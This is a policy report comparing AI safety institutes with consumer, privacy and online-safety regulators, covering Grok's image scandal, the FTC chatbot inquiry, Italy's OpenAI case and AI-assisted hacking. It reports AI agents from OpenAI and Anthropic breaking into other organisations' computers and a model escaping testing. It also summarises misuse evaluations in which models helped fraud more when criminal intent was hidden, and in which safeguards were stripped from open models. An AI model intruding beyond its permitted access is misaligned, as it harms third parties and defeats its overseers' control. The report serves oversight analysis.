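A decision could take a long time, judging by an earlier case against X. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million over part of it two years later, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

Among the American states, California acted fastest. On 16 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images. ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reports that he gave the company five days to respond. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that a month later he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and that he planned a permanent AI accountability programme in his office.

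Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, 11 months after xAI introduced the button. Both states rely on consumer-protection law, so their argument is largely about whether the companies were honest. Virginia claims that the companies told the public they had safeguards when they didn't, and that X made misleading statements in January about its repairs. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. At that rate, 1,000 violations could bring a penalty of $2.5 million, and 100,000 could bring $250 million. The company replied that such content has no place on its services, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that the people who make the images should be prosecuted.

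The biggest change came when xAI limited the public Grok account on 8 January and extended the limits to its other versions on 14 January. None of these formal cases produced it. By then Ofcom and the ICO had both written to the companies, and the public was furious. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans that month. Informal pressure probably did more in two weeks than the investigations did in the following months, though Ofcom's findings show that it didn't fully solve the problem.

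### The inquiry into companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots, which act as friends or confidants, affect children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

The legal basis is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission demand written reports from companies without accusing them of anything. The vote was 3–0, according to the FTC. The resolution behind the orders, also from the FTC, approved the use of "any and all compulsory process" and listed the subjects. The companies had to explain how they:

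- test for harmful effects before and after release;
- create and approve the chatbots' characters;
- tell users about the risks;
- enforce age limits;
- use what people reveal in conversation.

They had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

In June 2026, nine months after sending its orders, the FTC had still not published its report. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, report that the study will also guide the commission's enforcement. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that the commission had chosen only a few companies because he didn't want to describe an industry that had changed since the study began. By then, at least seven states had passed their own laws on how chatbots may treat minors.

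The study can't lead to a fine, so there has been no penalty to appeal. If the FTC finds that a company deceived parents, it will have to open a separate case. Still, the FTC compelled companies to describe their pre-release testing, which an institute could only request.

The Grok affair also shows that such an account may prevent little, because it may cover only the risks regulators thought to ask about. xAI was one of the seven companies, and its answers would have been due around the end of October 2025, two months before it introduced the "Edit Image" button. The FTC had asked about companions and children, not photo editing, so even a complete and honest reply might not have mentioned the danger.

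### Italy's fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

The full investigation ended on 2 November 2024. The Garante decided that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also objected that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to it. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis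 Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025. On 18 March 2026, almost three years after the breach, the court annulled the fine and the campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm, explains that the court ruled only that the Garante had no jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

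The problem came from the EU's system of lead authorities. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that OpenAI had no EU office at the time of the breach, so any national authority could act. OpenAI later set up a European base in Ireland, while the Italian case was still open. A company under investigation can therefore change which regulator is entitled to judge it, even if it opens the new office for ordinary business reasons, as OpenAI may have done.

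ADVANT Nctm considers the result effectively a defeat on the merits, and that seems right. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, but only on points of law. The Irish authority could in principle examine the same conduct, but it would be starting more than three years late, and the product has changed many times since.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe and none still in force. This slightly understates enforcement, because the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. Even so, two fines from one national authority amount to little enforcement of the GDPR, which covers some 450 million people.

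The 2023 emergency order achieved more than the fine. It took effect almost immediately, and OpenAI changed its product to get the order lifted.

### Regulators and institutes compared

The headcounts below are approximate, and the regulators' staff also cover a great deal besides AI.

| | FTC and state attorneys general | ICO, Ofcom and CMA | EU data-protection authorities | The institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
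| **Trigger** | Complaints, news reports or a choice to study an industry | Complaints, breach reports, news reports | Complaints, breach reports, news reports | A new model, usually one the developer offers |
| **Legal power** | Demand records, obtain orders, seek penalties | Demand records, order changes, fine; Ofcom can ask a court to block a site | Demand records, halt data processing, fine | None over companies |
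| **Evidence** | Company records, advertising, testimony | Company records, tests with ordinary accounts | Company records, risk assessments | Their own tests, sometimes with safeguards removed |
| **Access to unreleased models** | No routine access, but the FTC can demand records of earlier tests | No routine access, but the ICO can investigate how a company trains a model on personal data | As for the ICO | Yes, if the developer agrees |
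| **Openness** | Lawsuits are public; answers to studies are mostly confidential | Name the company and publish most decisions | Publish many decisions | Publish some results; others are secret |
| **Right of appeal** | Courts | Tribunals for the ICO and Ofcom, the High Court for the CMA | National courts | None, because they make no binding decisions |
| **Staff** | About 1,000 at the FTC | Roughly 1,000 or more at each | A few hundred at most in Ireland and Italy | More than 100 technical staff at UK AISI; CAISI gives no figure |

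Regulators can compel and punish, but they mostly arrive late. The institutes can arrive early, but only by invitation.

OpenAI could appeal against the Garante in open court and win, as a company should be able to when a regulator exceeds its authority. Anthropic had much less protection in June, when Howard Lutnick ordered it to withdraw two models. Appeals make everyday regulation slower, but they also give companies a reason to trust it.

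Neither institute has a visible role in any of the three cases. This is unsurprising for CAISI, given its mandate, but UK AISI's criminal misuse team does work on child sexual abuse. The team may well have advised Ofcom or the Home Office privately, but as far as is publicly known, Ofcom tested Grok itself.

### Duties to look ahead

The law does sometimes require companies to look for everyday harms in advance. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content before it makes any significant change to its design, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires something similar of very large platforms. Under European and British data-protection law, a company must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult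 the regulator before it starts.

As written, these duties should have led X to identify the danger in Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports under the EU law. None mentioned Grok as a risk, although it was already part of the network. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Europe should enforce its existing duties before adding more, such as the EU's new ban on AI tools that digitally undress people.

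The Canadian investigation found the same weakness in the companies' privacy assessments. xAI had considered that someone might use its model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation, but not that large numbers of people might. It rated the risk of an occasional sexual deepfake "low", given its existing safeguards. It didn't separately assess the Grok account that replies in public threads, where most of the trouble occurred. X had assessed an older image model but didn't update that assessment to cover the new one until March 2026, after the scandal.

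A company that writes its own assessment has a reason to rate the risk as low. Under the European rules, a low rating also exempts it from consulting the regulator. Nobody outside xAI had to check the rating before launch, and the company may not have had the staff to check it properly either. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

An advance duty would work better if independent testers had to try the product before launch. Ofcom's researchers could later test Grok with their own accounts and devices, and testers could have done much the same with the "Edit Image" button before its release. They wouldn't have needed security clearances or secret threat information. The main ethical limit is that nobody may create illegal images of children, even as a test, but testers could still have found plenty of problems using pictures of consenting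 adults. Companies already let the institutes run this sort of test for weapons risks, but no regulator has a right to run one on an unreleased image generator.

Dufresne wants Canada's Parliament to make privacy assessments compulsory for high-risk activities and to let him issue orders and fines. Compulsory assessments alone would have changed little here, since both companies had carried out assessments and still missed the problem. The power to issue orders would have mattered more, because he could have made the companies suspend the image generator in June.

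Regulators with emergency powers are the other exception, because they sometimes act quickly. The Garante stopped ChatGPT in Italy ten days after a leak. British ministers have no specific power to stop a model that can break into a hospital's network, so the everyday-harm regulator had more power in this respect. But its order still came after the harm and applied only in Italy.

Ofcom can't yet move that fast. To get even an interim court order, it needs to show that a provider is probably breaking the rules, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests that Parliament could let Ofcom require a provider to act immediately in urgent cases, with suitable safeguards. With that power, Ofcom could have told X on 12 January, the day it opened its investigation, to remove the "Edit Image" button.

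## Which threats fall between the two sets of bodies?

Fraud, child sexual abuse images and AI-assisted hacking are common enough that police and regulators deal with them every day. They also depend on the same models, and often the same weak safeguards, that worry people who test for weapons risks. Britain has given its institute some of the work on these crimes. A wave of hacking in autumn 2026 showed how ordinary crimes can together become a national problem.

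### The institute's crime team

The AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, started slowly. Ministers announced it in February 2025, and in July the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* sets out the team's plan to identify which stages of a crime AI could help with most, test models on those stages, search anonymised usage data for signs of misuse, and have specialists play the part of criminals. The team also planned to test consumer products built on the models, such as image editors.

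The team's work on fraud has produced the most detailed public results. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It divided each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims, with two questions for each stage. The user admitted to planning a crime in some conversations and gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security, in others. Police and policy experts helped write the marking scheme, and another AI model graded the answers to all 20,088 questions.

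On practical usefulness, 88.5 percent of the answers got one of the two lowest grades, meaning the model refused or gave only general information. About 5.6 percent contained material that a fraudster could use immediately, or something even more useful. Among answers from models altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5 percent did. Models gave more help when the criminal purpose was hidden behind innocent questions than when it was stated.

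Mai and colleagues conclude that text-generating models currently add little to the risk of fraud. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but they studied only text, and a cloned voice or faked video call may be far more persuasive. The average also understates what a persistent criminal could get, since 5.6 percent of 20,088 is more than 1,100 usable answers, and a fraudster can ignore the refusals. The study dates from February 2026, so newer models may well do better.

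Making an image of child sexual abuse is a crime even in a test, so developers could not directly check whether their models would produce one. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes legislation, introduced in November 2025, that lets the government authorise a few organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. The institute helped shape the legislation and agreed to work with the Home Office on the conditions. It also wrote a voluntary protocol with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, for developers and the websites that host models. Authorised testers could look for the kind of problem that X and xAI missed in Grok, provided the developer gave them access before launch.

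This work makes the institute less focused on catastrophe, since fraud and abuse images are everyday harms. But it approaches them much as it approaches weapons. It works with the Home Office, national-security officials and experts on serious crime, and it produces measurements and advice rather than deciding complaints from fraud victims.

### When small intrusions add up

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using programs that let a language model carry out a break-in step by step. Security professionals had designed these programs to test networks with the owner's permission. Criminals were running them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

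*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The programs' advantages were speed, thoroughness and low cost. They were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might not be.

Officials took some time to see the pattern. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), when the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the large number of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September.

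ARTEX, a program anyone could download free, attracted the most attention. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November FBI alert that describes some intrusions in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations. ARTEX's developer took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

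On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Days earlier, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" automated attacks, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no victims and described no physical damage, so the public can't tell whether any attack came close to disabling a critical system.

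The FBI also explained that these attacks quickly chain several minor configuration mistakes until the attacker controls the network. It therefore told companies to start with the mistakes that could lead an attacker to something important, rather than work down a list ranked by severity. A country faces a similar problem with breach reports. Each might look minor to a regulator, but several together might show that someone is trying to reach the electricity grid.

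The clearest figures come from Japan's privacy regulator. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a note on recent leaks, counts 166 reports of unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in October was about five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year. Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*), and the government promised emergency measures.

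It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. The commission's note doesn't mention AI, though Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. A company and its contractor may both report the same leak, so one attack on a shared supplier could produce many reports. But the count leaves out banks and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere. Of the 830 October reports, 588 involved 100,000 people or fewer, and few of those would have alarmed a security agency individually.

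Neither set of bodies deals well with this kind of attack. The institutes mostly measure the hardest attack a model can complete, and these attacks were easy. The American classified benchmark also tests for exceptional ability, and the voluntary framework excludes open models. A cheap open model running ARTEX could therefore do a lot of damage without counting as dangerous. A privacy regulator would see the damage, but it penalizes companies that failed to protect their data, not the attackers or the model's developer.

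### Four invented incidents

Where information about a threat goes matters as much as the powers each body has. The details of the following cases are invented, but the reporting routes are those likely to be used in Britain and the United States.

A voice-cloning fraud ring collects clips of young people from social media, clones their voices and phones their grandparents to ask for bail money. Forty people send £3,000 each. The victims and their banks find out first. Police could arrest the gang, banks could freeze its accounts, and the company that sells the voice software could cut it off.

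A victim of a voice-cloning scam knows only that the caller sounded like her grandson. Her report gives the phone number, the bank account and the sum, so police could receive 40 reports without learning which software the gang used. Mai and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely specify the AI model. The software company would not know that its checks had failed, and the criminal misuse team would have no particular reason to test that product.

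Altered open-weight models are one such threat. For example, a man could download an image model, remove its filters, train it on photographs of pupils at a local school and share the resulting abuse images on a private forum. Because he runs the model on his own computer, its developer can't see what he is doing. The first to find out might be a pupil who recognises herself, or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such images. It once found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on a single forum in a month.

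Police can arrest the man, and Ofcom can investigate the forum if the Online Safety Act covers it. A hosting site can delete the altered model if he has uploaded it, but nobody can delete private copies. The police would rightly concentrate on finding the children, so they might not tell the institute which model he altered or how easily he removed its filters. The institute would need both facts to improve its advice to developers.

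On a Friday night, a ransomware group uses AI agents to attack 600 small organisations. By Sunday the agents have locked the computers of 25 of them, including several dentists, a school and a firm that maintains software for water pumps. The victims find out about the attack from the ransom notes.

The dentists and the school hold personal data, so they would probably have to tell the ICO within 72 hours. In that time, a single agent that takes three hours per intrusion could break into 24 more organisations. Police can pursue the group, and the NCSC can help the victims and warn others. If the pump firm lost no personal data, it might have no duty to tell the ICO. It could call the NCSC, or restore its systems from a backup and keep quiet. The law might therefore not require the report that mattered most to the country. The 24-hour reporting rule in Britain's cyber security bill would help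 if it covered the firm.

**A suspicious series of biology questions.** Over three weeks, a customer asks a chatbot 60 questions about growing bacteria. A textbook could answer each one, but a weapons specialist might recognise their order as a route to a weapon. Only the developer can see the conversation. It can close the account and contact the police or, in the United States, one of the FBI's weapons coordinators. Either institute could judge how useful the answers were, but neither investigates people.

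The customer is probably a student, but the developer's staff may not have the secret knowledge needed to be sure. If they close the account, the customer can ask a competitor's chatbot the remaining questions, and neither company will see the whole series. To piece it together, the companies would have to share private conversations. Data-protection law allows disclosures to police to prevent crime, though a cautious company might wait for stronger evidence. The ICO, which has no role in biological weapons, could therefore help by explaining when a company may pass on such a warning. If the customer used an open-weight model at home, no company would see the questions or be able to warn anyone.

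### Existing channels

Information already moves fairly well from the British institute to the security services and then to the public. After two models solved the institute's Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The institute's links with regulators are looser. In the 2025 statement published by UK Parliament, ministers named several partners for the institute, none of which regulates everyday harms. The institute speaks regularly to Ofcom, but those conversations don't oblige either side to share its findings.

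The ICO and the NCSC have a more formal arrangement, a memorandum they signed in September 2023. Under it, the ICO shares information about cyber incidents with the NCSC, mainly in anonymous or aggregated form. The NCSC does not tell the ICO about an organisation that has asked it for help unless that organisation agrees. This restriction makes sense because a company that feared a fine might otherwise not ask for help. But in the ransomware case, the ICO could know about the dentists and the NCSC about the pump firm, and it might take a while for anyone to connect the two incidents.

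In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, proposed a better link, a Home Office-funded AI crime taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. Its report, Burton's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), found evidence that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially, particularly financial crime, abuse images, phishing and romance scams. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) describes the taskforce as a single point of contact that would collect police data on the tools criminals use and how those tools spread. In the voice-cloning case, such a taskforce might notice that the same software kept turning up. It would also need data from the ICO and from developers, because police never hear about many victims and suspicious customers.

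In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was not among the first members of CAISI's TRAINS taskforce. Its chairman helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, but a fraud investigator who finds a new jailbreak needs a routine way to report it to the testers.

### Arguments for keeping the tracks apart

The best argument for separation is that it lets each body focus. There are a great many everyday cases, and each has a victim who deserves an answer. If UK AISI had to investigate every AI-assisted scam, it would soon have no staff left to test for a biological weapon that may never appear. The criminal misuse team avoids this problem by studying types of crime rather than individual cases.

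Secrecy is another reason. A regulator that fines a company must normally show it the evidence, and the company can appeal. If the evidence came from a classified test, the regulator would have to disclose it or ask a court to accept a penalty the company couldn't properly challenge.

Companies' trust matters most while testing is voluntary, and would matter less if the law required developers to submit their models. The 2025 statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), describes the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with companies. A developer that lends testers a model without safeguards would share less if it expected them to send every result to a regulator that could fine it. Keeping testers separate from regulators protects developers only partly, because the Federal Trade Commission can already demand a company's records of its own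 tests.

These reasons justify separate staff, secure rooms and rules on how regulators may use test results, but they don't justify withholding a new jailbreak from fraud investigators or a pattern of fraud from the people who test safeguards.

### Arguments for joining them

The two tracks often rely on the same safeguards. A model has one set of trained refusals, even if the developer adds special filters for biology or hacking. Mai and colleagues got more help with fraud by splitting a crime into harmless-looking questions, as the imaginary biology customer did. A trick that works for romance scams won't necessarily work for pathogens, where the filters are usually stricter, but testers would want to try it.

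Minor crimes could also provide early warning. Fraudsters make many attempts and have money to gain from each, so they are likely to find a weakness before a terrorist group does. South Korean banks and Japanese retailers reported ordinary data thefts in the same months that attackers were learning to use agents at scale. Better sharing of these reports might have shown officials the common methods sooner. The warning would be less useful for biology, because new fraud methods provide little evidence about who can grow a virus.

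Discrimination is the hardest case for both tracks because its victims may not know about it. Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025, and UKTN reports that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, criticised the change. Kyle had reason to think that regulators could learn about bias from complaints, as they do with other everyday harms. But if a recruitment model gives slightly lower scores to women who have taken maternity leave, a rejected applicant doesn't know her score or how it compares with a man's, so she doesn't know she has grounds to complain.

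Bias of that kind can stay hidden through thousands of cases, so someone has to test for it directly. The institute's methods would work well, since testers could submit the same application many times and change only the career break. But a security institute that took this work back would probably have to choose again between staffing it and staffing work on cyberattacks, and last time it chose cyberattacks. An equality regulator with its own testers, using the institute's free software, would have a better chance of finding the bias and could also act on it.

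On balance, the arguments for joining the two tracks favor sharing methods and warnings over a full merger. A merged body would constantly struggle to stay focused. A small joint team could collect information from both sides on which model a criminal used, how they got past its safeguards, and whether the same method works elsewhere. The team would not need victims' names, and only the last question might require a classified test.

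### A consumer lawsuit against catastrophic risk

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court, using a law against everyday harms to try to prevent a catastrophe. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

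The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which people more often use against misleading advertising or hidden fees. The law lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call several practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence.

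Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI took days to discover. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The plaintiffs argue from this evidence that the companies know their systems are dangerous, can't reliably control them and are building stronger ones anyway.

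The argument is strongest on the break-ins, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal and the victims are real. Using them to justify a halt on all new models is harder. No American statute clearly bans self-improving AI, so the plaintiffs will probably have to show that it breaks some other legal duty or persuade the judge that it is unfair. An executive's estimate of danger is evidence of what he believes, but a court can't use it to determine which models are unsafe or what would make them safe.

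To have standing, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which this law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023, California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer over the staff time the association spent responding to the insurer's policy. The non-profits could try a similar argument. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

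If the plaintiffs won, one state judge would have more power over frontier models than either institute, but would have no laboratory, secret intelligence or authority over developers in China. Obtaining the companies' internal safety tests and incident records might be more useful than winning. The plaintiffs could ask the court to order the companies to hand these over if the case survives early attempts to dismiss it. A judge could compel the companies to produce evidence that the institutes can only request, while keeping the dangerous details sealed.

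## Do other governments divide the work in the same way?

Few other governments separate work on catastrophic misuse from work on everyday harm the way Britain and the United States do. The European Union gives one office powers over both. Japan is adding national-security tests to an institute that also advises companies on data quality, and China's main AI regulator also censors the country's internet.

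### One law in Brussels

The EU's AI Act covers systems ranging from chatbots presented as human to models that could help someone make a weapon. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), is responsible for the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattack and loss of control. It also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which Britain and the United States mostly leave to regulators and courts. The same law requires developers to assess and reduce all of these risks.

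These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must, for example, tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. No British law or American federal law requires that.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), it can request information, request access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom's maximum is higher, at 10 percent, but Ofcom can't demand access to a model on the grounds that the model might help someone grow a pathogen.

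So far the AI Office has used these powers gently. It prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, discussions with a developer about how it handles risk, and keeps formal measures for cases where these fail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the AI Office, had found its approach before August "very cooperative".

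The Commission became blunter after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall over specific incidents.

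By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The doubts probably arise because much of the Act applies to products that companies put on the European market, and a model that escapes from a laboratory in California may not be on any market yet. If the Act doesn't cover such models, the EU's powers would be weakest before release, which is when British and American testers do their most useful work.

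The AI Office is also short of people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38. The two articles may be counting some of the same people. Even if they aren't, the total of 74 is less than half the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, a figure quoted in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

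### Who handles which case in Europe

The AI Office shares some of the work with national authorities. For the transparency rules and the list of banned practices, the split depends mainly on who made the product:

| Product | Who enforces |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that made the underlying model | The AI Office |
| An AI feature built into a very large platform or search engine | The AI Office |
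| A Dutch start-up's chatbot, built on another company's model | The Dutch authorities |
| A chatbot that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

Europe handles the two kinds of harm together at the level of the model, but many ordinary complaints still go to other authorities. If the Dutch start-up didn't tell its users that they were talking to a machine, the Dutch authorities would handle it. If its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent because the underlying model had weak safeguards, the AI Office could take it up with the model's developer. If the chatbot leaked users' messages, the case would go to a data-protection authority under a different law.

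The AI Office is responsible for Grok both because xAI made the model and the chatbot and because X is a very large platform. According to the European Commission, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026. The office can now ask xAI about such images as well as whether its model can help with a cyberattack. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

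The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from people and businesses, for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and for firms that build products on someone else's model. If the last channel works, a small firm that discovers a jailbreak while investigating fraud will have somewhere to report it, which British and American firms mostly lack.

The EU covers both kinds of harm in a single law, but the rules are taking effect at different times. The AI Office can already ask a developer about biological weapons. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, so applicants who suspect that a biased model rejected them must wait until then for the rules that cover their case.

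The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for that purpose, so the European arrangement is not a free choice against a security track. The Commission has no equivalent of GCHQ or the NSA to build a classified benchmark. Unlike the British and American institutes, it has a permanent law with penalties behind it, but there is no public sign that secret intelligence shapes its tests.

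### Japan adds security to a broad institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, the third after Britain's and America's. According to its profile, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (Japan AISI, 2026), the institute is part of a government technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat, but also those for health, farming and transport.

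Akiko Murakami, the executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, spent most of her career at IBM and is still chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. Adam Beaumont, by contrast, came to Britain's institute from GCHQ. The Japanese institute's publications are also civilian, and include guides to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), managing data quality, responding to incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. Its working groups deal with healthcare and robotics.

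Japan's institute is much smaller than the UK's. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office lists 31 staff, some of whom also hold other jobs, against about 200 at UK AISI in September 2025. It also lists a supplementary budget of ¥380 million, or about £1.9 million at the comparison's exchange rate, against UK AISI's initial £100 million. The two sums cover different periods, but no reasonable adjustment for that would close the gap.

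Japan adopted its first national AI plan in December 2025. A draft of the plan named criminal misuse and disinformation among the risks, and the government planned to double the staff of its AI safety institute, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. Six months later, ministers were rewriting the plan. Computer Weekly (2026) links the revision to models such as Claude Mythos that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

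*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 14 July 2026) tells the institute to evaluate frontier AI "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security" and to assess how good models are at hacking. This sounds much like CAISI's mandate. But the institute keeps its work on guidelines and standards for ordinary users, and the plan calls for a mechanism to connect the institute's test results to the rules and operations of the relevant ministries. Neither Britain nor the United States has published such a mechanism.

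The rest of the plan does not divide the work very sharply. A single item makes the National Police Agency a lead body against AI-assisted cyberattacks, fraud, and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Cabinet Office and the Consumer Affairs Agency will advise people harmed by AI and press companies to set up complaints systems. Japan's AI law imposes no fines, so it gives none of these bodies the kind of leverage the AI Office has.

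Japan's main difficulty is access, because it has no company near the frontier and its testers depend on foreign developers. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports that by November, during the surge in data thefts, the government planned to ask American AI companies for early access to their data on software vulnerabilities. Britain also depends on foreign developers, but it has a stronger institute and closer intelligence ties to Washington.

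### Singapore and Canada stay broad

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts Singapore's institute and works with IMDA, a government body that regulates and promotes the technology and media industries (Singapore AISI). NTU lists testing, safe design, governance, and "content assurance" as the four initial areas of interest, none of which is specific to weapons.

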